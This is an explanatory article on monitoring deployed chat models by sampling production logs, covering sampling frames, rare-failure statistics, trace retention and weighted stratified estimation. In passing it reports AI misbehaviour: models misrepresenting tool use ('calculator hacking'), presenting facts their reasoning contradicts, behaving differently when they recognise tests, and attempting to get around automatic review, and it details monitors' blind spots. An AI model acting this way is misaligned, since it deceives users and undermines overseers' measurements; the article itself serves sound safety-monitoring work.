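# Sampling rare failures from production traffic: under-sampling, drift detection and replay

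## How is production traffic used to monitor a deployed model?

Production traffic consists of the requests that real users and programs send to a deployed AI model, together with the model's responses. Developers of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude log this traffic and study samples of it to learn how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use by stating something it has reason to think false, claiming work it has not done, or helping with a request it should refuse. They usually count in turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's response. A failure's prevalence is the share of turns that show it. Because most failures are uncommon, developers tend to state prevalence per 100,000 turns.

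In their review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as collecting and analysing runtime data to determine whether a system still operates as expected. For ordinary software, this mostly means watching response times, error rates and availability. A language model can do well on all of these while its answers get worse, because a harmful answer doesn't delay the response or trigger an error message. To catch such silent failures, a person or another model has to read the responses. There is not much evidence on how well this works. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own systems in some detail, but the logs are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the measurements.

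### Why developers look at real traffic as well as tests

Before a release, developers run test suites of prompts that are written by hand, generated by a model, or picked from old logs because earlier models handled them badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why such suites are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in deployment.

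One reason to monitor production traffic is coverage, because users do many things that test authors have not thought of and so have not written prompts for.

Test scores also don't directly show how often a failure occurs in real traffic because stress tests use prompts chosen to be hard, as they should. OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) include an evaluation named Challenging Prompts, which consists of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the evaluation's violence prompts and 5.7% of its hate prompts. In real traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 13.7 violence failures and 39.0 hate failures per 100,000 turns. The test rate is over a thousand times the real rate for violence and over a hundred times for hate, and violence failures are more common than hate failures only in the test.

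The remaining reason is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations, it classed nearly all of the test transcripts as tests, but only about one in twenty of the real conversations.

A sample of real traffic contains few or no examples of very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the lowest failure rate the company's method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures.

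### One conversation, from log to rate

Suppose a ChatGPT user sends four messages, and the third asks for the monthly payment on a loan. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a web search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and it is one of the 20 failure categories that Williams and colleagues track. The payment may well be correct, and the user probably notices nothing, but the server stores the conversation.

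That turn can be counted only if it is in the sampling frame, the set of logged turns from which the sample is drawn. The frame in the OpenAI study includes only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees' traffic, Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex, and requests made through the API (the interface by which other companies' software calls the model). For technical reasons, it also excludes every conversation with a file attachment. If the user had attached the loan contract, the turn would have been excluded. A failure that occurs mostly with attached files will therefore look rarer than it is, and a larger sample from the same frame will not correct this. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic for this reason.

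Software then strips account-linked identifiers and identifying information from the conversation, and turns are drawn at random from the frame. A turn's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample. OpenAI samples uniformly, so every eligible user turn has the same chance. Because the unit is the turn, a conversation with forty messages has about ten times as many chances to appear as one with four. A turn's weight is the inverse of its inclusion probability. If one turn in 1,000 enters the sample, each sampled turn represents 1,000 turns. Under uniform sampling, the weights are equal and cancel out when calculating a rate. They matter when a developer samples some turns more heavily than others.

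If the draw picks the third turn, a grader, either a model or a person, labels whether that turn shows a given failure. OpenAI uses GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, with a separate prompt for each category, and it judges only the last response in the conversation it receives. For misalignment categories, such as deceiving the user about tools, the grader also reads the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that the model being graded writes before it answers. Some categories are defined by what that reasoning contains. For example, OpenAI's "fabricated facts" category covers information that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise.

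The estimate itself is simple. If $N$ is the number of sampled turns and $K_c$ the number that the grader labels as failure $c$, the estimated prevalence is

$$\hat{\theta}_c = \frac{K_c}{N}$$

Williams and colleagues report 35.2 cases of calculator hacking and 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. They drew about 700,000 turns from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026. At those rates, a sample of that size would contain roughly 246 cases of calculator hacking and 26 self-harm failures. These are counts of labels, and a grader can miss real failures or flag turns that aren't failures.

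The developer can reuse the logged conversation to predict how a candidate model, one not yet released, will behave in deployment. Software cuts the log immediately after the user's third message and keeps everything before the cut, which is called the prefix. This removes the old model's response and the user's fourth message, which was a reply to that response. The candidate model then writes its own response to the prefix, and the same graders label it. This method is called replay, and OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. The developer uses the share of failing responses across all the prefixes to forecast the candidate's prevalence of failures after release.

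After release, the developer runs the same graders on the model's real traffic and compares the result with the forecast. OpenAI keeps the grading prompts fixed from forecast to comparison, because changing them could itself create a gap between the forecast and the outcome. The company reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts.

### Live filtering, log sampling, drift detection and replay

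Developers use production traffic in several ways that are easy to confuse, partly because some of them rely on the same kinds of classifier.

Live filtering acts on every request while the user waits. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. They can add instructions to steer a response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Because these classifiers process trillions of tokens, compute limits how carefully they can examine each exchange. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe of the model's internal activations uses very little compute to screen all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1% to compute.

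A filter decides how to handle each exchange, but the number it flags doesn't measure how common violations are, because that number omits violations the filter missed and includes harmless exchanges flagged by mistake. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduces the company's log-analysis tool, reports both kinds of error. The live classifiers sometimes missed violating content when a user asked for a translation, and sometimes flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés or players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

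The loan conversation went through offline sampling, in which a developer grades a random sample of logs. This happens too late to stop a failure, but no user is waiting, so the developer can use a slow, careful grader. Because the sample is random, the developer can use it to estimate how often a failure occurs across all the logs it was drawn from.

Drift detection looks for change over time. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) distinguishes two sorts: the real inputs can move away from those on which developers trained or validated the model (input drift), or the model can start to give different outputs to the same prompt (behaviour drift). Chat models usually generate text with some randomness, so two different answers to one prompt prove little, and a useful comparison has to be between whole distributions of responses. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and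 Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the response distribution as a reference and measuring either of two distances,

$$D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_{t-1}) \quad \text{or} \quad D(\hat{p}_t, \hat{p}_0)$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the estimated distribution in period $t$, $\hat{p}_0$ is the original baseline, and $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. Comparison with the previous period is suited to sudden jumps. A slow slide may never produce a large step from one period to the next, and then only the comparison with the baseline will reveal it. Either way, a large distance is evidence that something moved and leaves open whether the movement is harmful. The start of a school year could produce one.

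Finally, replay tests what a different model would do with the same inputs. Its value depends on replay fidelity, which is how closely the inputs, tools and settings match those the model would encounter in deployment. If the browser tool in a replay works differently from the one in ChatGPT, the candidate model may do something with the loan question that it would never do for a user, or fail to do something that it would.

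People also confuse replay with shadow deployment, in which a second model receives a copy of live requests as they arrive but users see only the production model's answers. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Shadow tests* recommends it for checking response times, error rates and configuration faults. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that the game company Roblox ran a search model with two billion parameters in shadow for a week before letting it influence what users saw. During that week, the median response time was under 200 milliseconds and no requests failed.

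Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, set replay and shadow traffic side by side as successive stages for testing changes to an e-commerce search system. In their replay stage, the old and new versions process the same stored requests, which allows a comparison request by request. Their shadow stage uses current requests in the live environment, but the two versions receive separate groups of requests, so that pairing is lost. A model scores the results in both stages, because no user has seen them. That is a real limitation. In one of their tasks, the first two phases of the search sent six configurations on from the shadow stage, and neither phase ended in a significant gain with real users. (Their experiments skipped replay, since restrictions on data access across regions ruled it out.)

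Shadow deployment has a further problem in chat. The user's next message responds to the production model, so the second model never carries on a conversation of its own. Single-turn replay has the same problem, but a developer can reuse a stored prefix, running it through ten candidate models or a hundred times through one.

### Finding new failures and counting known ones

Developers sample production traffic to discover kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet and to estimate how often known kinds occur. An estimate needs a fixed definition, a fixed grader and a sample with known inclusion probabilities. Discovery needs a broad sample and some way to notice problems that the grader's instructions don't cover. It doesn't need any of the three requirements for an estimate, because a few clear examples from any source may be enough to establish that a failure exists.

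*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used mainly for discovery. Claude extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation. The system then groups similar conversations into clusters, and Claude writes a title and summary for each cluster, which analysts can browse without reading the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic transcripts, Clio recovered the known distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, which is good evidence that it sorts topics well but weaker evidence that it finds failures. It has found some failures, including a network of automated accounts that generated search-engine spam. No single conversation in the network broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader checking one turn at a time could have passed them all.

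However, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations so that its summaries do not expose individuals. Analysts may therefore never see a failure that affects only a few users.

Williams and colleagues connect the two purposes by first using an automated audit to search the replayed responses for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They add anything important to the list of categories before freezing the graders and counting failures. Their one example of a new failure in ChatGPT traffic is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. They found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it before release.

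They also calculate how common a new failure must be for an audit of real traffic to find it reliably. They assume that the audit always notices a failure that appears at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 turns, a failure with a prevalence of 2.86 per 100,000 turns (roughly one in 35,000) should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If there are up to ten unknown failures at least this common, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. A clean audit is much weaker evidence that rarer failures are absent. The assumption that the audit always notices a failure that appears ten times is also generous, because the evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

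A uniform sample works well for counting fairly common failures, but rare ones are easier to find by sampling more heavily where they are likely to occur. One way is to divide the logs into strata, which are non-overlapping groups such as topics or levels of suspicion, and draw more turns from the riskier groups. More generally, importance sampling draws likely failures more often than they occur and then weights each draw to correct for this. Such a skewed sample can still be used to estimate a failure rate if the developer knows each turn's inclusion probability, or chance of being drawn. These probabilities are unknown for user complaints, so complaints can provide examples of a failure but not its prevalence. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly throughout, and they name stratified sampling as a possible extension for failures their method cannot reach.

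## Why does a random sample of logs miss rare, severe failures?

A uniform sample can miss a failure because it contains too few turns, because the failure happens in traffic outside the sampling frame, or because the logging system lost the record. A clean result looks the same in all three cases, and grading more turns solves only the first problem.

### Too few turns

Let $p$ be a failure's prevalence and $n$ the number of turns in a random sample. Each draw has a chance of $1-p$ of missing the failure, so the chance that the whole sample contains none is

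$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation is good when $p$ is small, and $np$ is the number of failures that the sample should contain on average.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and say it is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The same arithmetic applies to turns. If $p$ is one in 10 million and $n$ is 1 million, then $np$ is 0.1 and the chance of seeing no cases is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs $e^{-np}$ to be 0.05, which means $np = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, or about 30 million turns.

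The same calculation gives an upper bound on the prevalence when a sample contains no failures. If $p$ were larger than $3/n$, the chance of drawing such a sample would be less than 5%, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials.

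For the roughly 700,000 turns in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study, the rule gives an upper bound of one in 233,000. OpenAI gives a similar figure, one in 200,000 messages, as the lowest rate its method can measure. A failure at that rate would appear three or four times in the sample, enough to show that it exists but too few to estimate its rate precisely.

Measuring a rate takes far more data than seeing one case. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the error relative to the rate itself:

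$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means grading about 10 million turns if one in 100,000 turns fails. Even then, a 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 20% of the estimate, on either side.

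| Prevalence | Chance that 1 million turns contain at least one case | Turns for a 95% chance of at least one | Turns for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million | 1 billion |

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) generated new responses to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They describe this as enough to estimate rates as low as 0.001%, which is one case in the sample, but note that the true rate has to be about 0.003% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An exact 95% interval around a single case in 100,000 runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000, so a rate estimated from one case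 could be far too high or far too low.

### Why a reported 0% is an upper bound

The usual error bar is useless when a sample contains no failures, because its width is a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated failure rate and $n$ the sample size, and so shrinks to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that a zero-width interval suggests complete certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which keep a sensible width when $\hat\theta$ is zero. With no failures in $n$ turns, the upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval is about $3.8/n$, slightly more cautious than the rule of three.

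Bowyer and colleagues warn about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but a much larger sample can have the same problem when failures are rare. The usual error bar requires a reasonable number of failures in the sample as well as a large number of turns. For example, a sample of a million turns is too small if the expected number of failures in it is 0.1.

Safety reports still include zero results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs of a model on a task). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%, or about one in 930. The paper also cites the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports attempts to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples and states that the model made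 no such attempt. A rounded 0.0% is harder to interpret than a count, because a few failures in a large sample could also round to 0.0%.

If neither of two models fails in a sample, the sample also can't show which one is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand rollouts of each model typically produced no failures, which left an upper bound of about 0.15% on both failure rates and no evidence that the training had helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand rollouts to confirm that the trained copy failed less often.

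For a model that made no errors in a million attempts at variants of a mathematics question, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an error rate of 0 to 0.00053% instead of 0%. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.0003%. The wider range matches an exact two-sided interval at 99% confidence.

All these bounds hold only if the grader would recognise every failure in the sample. For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a sample of logs in which the grader found no failures. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

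### How common a new kind of failure must be for an audit to find it

An audit for unknown failures needs more than one case, because a single strange response among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues therefore based their audit threshold on ten cases, with at most a 5% risk of missing any of up to ten unknown failure types.

The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of the chances of missing each. If each chance is at most 0.05/10, or 0.5%, the total is at most 5%. The detectable-incidence threshold $\theta_\star$ is the smallest prevalence that meets this condition:

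$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta_\star^{\,k}(1-\theta_\star)^{N-k} \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

The left side is the chance of drawing nine or fewer cases in $N$ turns. When $N$ is large and the failure is rare, this chance depends almost entirely on the expected count $N\theta_\star$, and it falls to 0.5% when the expected count is about 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

The threshold depends much more on the assumption that the audit catches every failure type with ten or more cases than on the limit on the number of types. Allowing for a hundred unknown types instead of ten would raise the threshold only from 2.86 to about 3.4 per 100,000 turns. If the audit needed 50 cases to notice a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000, and if one case were enough, it would fall to about 0.76.

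The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, that is good evidence against a new failure that occurs at least once in 35,000 turns in the sampled traffic. It is almost no evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10 million turns, because such a failure would have had only a 7% chance of appearing in the sample.

### Failures that cluster in a few users or workflows

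The formulas above treat each draw as independent. That is reasonable if the developer picks turns one at a time from all the traffic, but it may be easier to pick some users or whole conversations and grade everything in them. Rare failures often have a particular trigger, such as an unusual instruction that one company's software attaches to every request, which makes them cluster.

Suppose 5 million users send 20 turns each. One user in 10,000 has a workflow that makes the model fail on every turn, so the prevalence per turn is also one in 10,000. A developer who picks 20,000 separate turns should find two failures on average, and has an 86% chance of finding at least one. Another developer picks 1,000 users and grades all 20 turns from each. This also comes to 20,000 turns and two failures on average, but the chance of finding any is only about 10%. When the sample does include an affected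 user, it usually contains 20 failures, so the estimated rate is ten times too high.

Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

$$\text{DE} = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of turns from each user and $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike those turns are. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example, $\rho$ is 1 and the design effect is 20, so 20,000 turns give an effective sample size of 1,000. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes this extreme case, in which measuring a second member of a cluster adds no information and the effective sample size is the number of clusters. Most real correlations are weaker. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational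 Research* puts the usual range at 0 to 0.2, and at 0.2 the design effect for 20 turns per user is 4.8. The rule-of-three bound for a clean sample of 20,000 turns would then be about 0.07%, compared with 0.015% for independent turns.

A standard error that adjusts for clusters doesn't help when the sample contains no failures. It adds up how far turns in the same cluster depart together from the average, so if no turn fails, it is zero. When Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data, it also gave intervals that were too narrow when samples were small.

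Picking turns one at a time avoids the problem for traffic the developer has already logged, but not for next month's traffic. If one customer's automated workflow causes most cases of a failure, the rate can double or nearly vanish when that customer changes its software.

### Rare failures and expected harm

Some failures that occur only once in 10 million turns could be far worse than the common ones. If they weren't, a developer might accept missing them. Williams and colleagues measured 322.3 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Suppose, using invented costs, that each case costs the user \$1 in wasted time, and that once in 10 million turns the model does something that costs \$100,000, such as deleting a company's records.

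| Failure | Cases per 100,000 turns | Cost per case | Expected cost per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | \$1 | \$322 |
| Deleted records | 0.01 | \$100,000 | \$1,000 |

The deletions account for about three quarters of the expected cost but raise the combined failure rate only from 322.30 to 322.31 per 100,000. In a random sample of 1 million turns, the developer would find over 3,000 fabricated facts and have about a 90% chance of finding no deletions. If the developer then halved the rate of fabricated facts, the combined failure rate would fall by half, but the expected cost would fall by only 12%.

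The ranking depends on the assumed costs. At \$10,000 per deletion, fabricated facts would be the larger problem. But even if the developer knows the costs exactly, a sample with no deletions can't establish the ranking. With no deletions in 1 million turns, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per 100,000 by the rule of three. At \$100,000 per deletion, that would be \$30,000 per 100,000 turns, over 90 times the expected cost of the fabricated facts.

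### Traffic outside the sampling frame

The sampling frame in the OpenAI study excludes Codex, Enterprise customers, Temporary Chats and conversations with attachments, among other traffic. For GPT-5.4, it also covers only the period from 7 to 21 days after release, so a failure that users encountered mainly in the first week, or that began in the second month, would be missing or underrepresented.

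Severe failures seem likely in some of the excluded traffic. A coding agent can change files, an attached document can contain hostile instructions, and a user with something to hide may prefer a Temporary Chat. Sheahan and Carroll raise a similar concern about WildChat, whose users agreed to make their conversations public and so may have kept sensitive matters out of them. The exclusions could also bias the sample in the other direction, since Enterprise customers may well provoke fewer failures than the general public. It isn't possible to tell from the sampled logs which is true.

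To see why a larger sample doesn't help, suppose that 60% of traffic is in the frame and has one failure per 100,000 turns, while the excluded 40% has 20. The overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 20 = 8.6 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

A developer who grades 10 million turns from the frame will get an estimate close to 1, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. Grading 100 million turns narrows the interval to about 0.94 to 1.06, which makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is still less than one-eighth of the true value.

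Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, named this the big data paradox and derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho_{Y,R} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

In this formula, $n$ is the sample size, $N$ is the population size, $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and $\rho_{Y,R}$ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample. Random sampling from the whole population keeps this correlation close to zero, at around $1/\sqrt{N}$. If part of the population can't enter the sample and behaves differently, the correlation is larger, and it multiplies a term that grows with the population. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that even a small correlation can then destroy most of a sample's value. The design effect doesn't capture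 this loss because it measures extra random variation, not bias.

An estimate from the 10 million turns in the example has about the same expected squared error as one from 15,000 turns picked at random from all the traffic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse, real case, comparing three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. One survey recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, and in May it was too high by 17 percentage points. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points in May.

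Bradley and colleagues could calculate the error because they had the correct figures from official counts. An AI developer usually has no such benchmark for the traffic it can't read. Weighting can't correct for excluded traffic either, because the sample contains no turns from it to weight. The developer needs some data from the missing traffic. Williams and colleagues studied one excluded product in a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions. Those sessions came from OpenAI employees and only from cases where the researchers had the full state of the code, so that sample has a restricted frame too.

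### Records lost before sampling

A turn that belongs in the frame can also be missing because the logging system didn't keep it. Engineers who run large online services have studied this problem for traces, which record a request's path through every program that handles it. Each step in a trace is called a span. For a chat assistant, the spans might cover the user's message, a web search, the search results and the final answer. Detailed traces are expensive to transmit and store, so many services keep only some of them.

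In head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, keeps 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%. Since the decision comes before anything has gone wrong, a failing request is no more likely to be kept than any other. If a service handles 100 million turns, ten of which contain a severe failure, and keeps 0.1% of traces, the chance that it keeps even one of the ten is about 1%. The 100,000 traces it keeps still give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but the developer can no longer draw more.

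In tail sampling, the system records every request and decides whether to keep its trace after the request finishes, so the decision can depend on what happened. *Sampling*, a documentation page from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, gives the example of keeping every trace that contains an error, which head sampling alone can't guarantee. The resulting logs overrepresent errors, so developers have to weight the traces to estimate a rate from them.

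Zhang and colleagues estimate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collection capacity of head sampling at 1%, and in one of their tests it halved the number of requests the service could handle. The system must also hold all the spans of a trace in one place until the request finishes. According to *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021), adding or removing machines during this time can leave traces incomplete. Under heavy load, some commercial products switch to head sampling or drop spans, so they may lose records just when the service is behaving unusually.

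An incomplete trace can hide a failure even when the conversation is in the logs. To recognise calculator hacking, for example, a grader has to see that the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic. If the span recording that tool call is missing, the grader sees only a plausible answer. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes saving storage by keeping only selected spans within each trace. That would be safe for detecting failures only if the selection kept the spans that graders need.

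Tail sampling also depends on a symptom that software can detect, usually an error code or a slow response. Harmful model responses often have neither, so rules built for ordinary software would mostly discard them as healthy traffic. A developer would need to add a classifier that checks the content of responses, and any failures it missed would be no more likely to be kept than normal turns.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, Hindsight, reduces the overhead by holding every trace briefly in each machine's memory and collecting it only if a symptom appears. They consider tens of seconds long enough, because faults such as errors and delays are noticeable quickly. But some model failures take much longer to notice. A programmer may discover weeks later that code from the model leaks a password, and by then the system will have overwritten the trace.

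## How can logs be stratified and weighted to find rare failures and still estimate their rate?

A developer who can grade only a few thousand turns can draw more of them from the parts of the logs where failures are likely, then weight the results to estimate the failure rate across the whole sampling frame.

### From a cheap score to a weighted estimate

A fast classifier first scores every turn in the frame for how likely it is to contain the failure. The classifier can be a small model, a probe of the deployed model's activations or a list of keywords. The developer converts the scores into inclusion probabilities, either by sorting turns into strata and setting the number to draw from each, or by giving every turn its own probability. The developer draws turns at random with those probabilities, records the probability of each drawn turn, and passes the turns to a slower, more careful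 grader. In the final count, the developer weights each failure by the inverse of its turn's inclusion probability.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend on the sampling probabilities the developer actually used.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ shows the failure and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability, and let $S$ be the sample. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 and *Stratified Sampling* gives in its general form, estimates the total number of failures in the log:

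$$\hat{T}_{HT} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The estimated prevalence is the sum of $y_i/\pi_i$ over the sampled turns, divided by the total number of turns $N$, where $y_i$ is 1 if turn $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of sampling that turn. Turn $i$ adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$, so its average contribution is $y_i$. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any known sampling probabilities, as long as no failing turn has a probability of zero.

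With strata, the developer draws $n_h$ of the $N_h$ turns in stratum $h$, and each has an inclusion probability of $n_h/N_h$. If the grader finds $k_h$ failures there, the estimator and its standard error become

$$\hat{T}_{st} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $p_h$ is the true failure rate in the stratum. (The standard error leaves out a small correction for not drawing the same turn twice.) This estimator is unbiased if the draws within each stratum are random and every stratum that could contain a failure gets at least one.

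In importance sampling, the developer makes $n$ separate draws and picks turn $i$ with probability $q_i$ each time. A uniform draw would pick it with probability $1/N$, so the weight is the ratio of the two:

$$\hat{\theta}_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y_{i_k}\,\frac{1/N}{q_{i_k}}$$

This estimate is unbiased if, again, every failing turn has a positive probability of being sampled (Hesterberg, 1995, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*). A common variant, the ratio estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. It has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, and it can be much less accurate for rare events because it also depends on the weights of turns that didn't fail. In one of Hesterberg's simulations, with 40 draws and an event of probability 1%, the plain estimate's mean squared error was about 36 times smaller than that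 of simple random sampling, while the ratio estimate's was 1.7 times larger. The plain estimate is normally the better choice when $N$ is known.

### A log with 500 failures and 20,000 labels

Suppose a log contains 10 million turns. The classifier flags 100,000 of them, which contain 400 failures, and the other 9.9 million contain 100. The true total is 500, or 5 per 100,000 turns. The developer doesn't know these failure counts and can grade 20,000 turns.

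A uniform sample contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The standard error of the estimated total is about 500, as large as the total.

If the developer grades 10,000 turns from each group, the expected number of failures in the sample rises to 40, nearly all of them flagged. Dividing 40 failures by 20,000 turns would give a prevalence of 200 per 100,000, which is 40 times too high. With the correct weights, each flagged failure counts as 10 and each unflagged one as 990. The standard error falls to about 320.

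The allocation with the smallest standard error is known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician who, as *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) recounts, proved the result in 1934. When all turns cost the same to grade, SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives the share for each stratum as its size times its standard deviation $S_h$, divided by the sum of those products:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_i N_i S_i}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

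The product is about 6,300 for the flagged turns and 31,500 for the unflagged ones, so 83% of the labels should go to the unflagged turns. This holds even though a flagged turn is about 400 times as likely to fail, because the product is proportional to the size of the stratum but grows only with the square root of the failure rate.

| Design | Flagged and unflagged turns graded | Expected failures in sample | Standard error of estimated total | Weight of one unflagged failure |
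|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 200 and 19,800 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Neyman allocation | 3,340 and 16,660 | 14 | 270 | 590 |
| Equal split | 10,000 and 10,000 | 40 | 320 | 990 |
| Nine-tenths flagged | 18,020 and 1,980 | 72 | 710 | 5,000 |
| Flagged only | 20,000 and 0 | 80 | 45, around 400 instead of 500 | none |

Grading only flagged turns is the best way to find failures to debug, and should yield 80 of them. But it is a bad way to estimate the failure rate, because almost all the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the unflagged turns. In the equal split, unflagged turns contribute a standard error of 315 and flagged turns only 63.

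The weight of 990 makes estimates from the equal split vary widely. About nine samples in ten contain no unflagged failure and give an estimate near 400. Most of the others contain one, which adds 990 and raises the estimate to about 1,390. The estimates average 500 because the method is unbiased, but hardly any are close to 500.

The calculated error bar doesn't reflect this. If the grader finds no unflagged failures, that stratum adds nothing to the usual error bar, and the 95% interval runs from about 275 to 525. Even if the unflagged turns contained 1,000 failures instead of 100, the grader would still have a 36% chance of finding none in the sample. It is safer to report the strata separately and apply the rule of three to the unflagged one. If 10,000 turns sampled from 9.9 million contain no failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 2,970 failures in that stratum.

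Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the developer is trying to learn. A pilot study may not supply them. If a pilot sample of 2,000 unflagged turns contains no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no further labels to unflagged turns. If the developer uses the rule-of-three bound as the failure rate instead, the formula assigns them 98% of the labels. The allocation doesn't have to be exact, though. In this example, sending anywhere from 70% to 90% of labels to the unflagged turns gives a standard error within 5% of the minimum.

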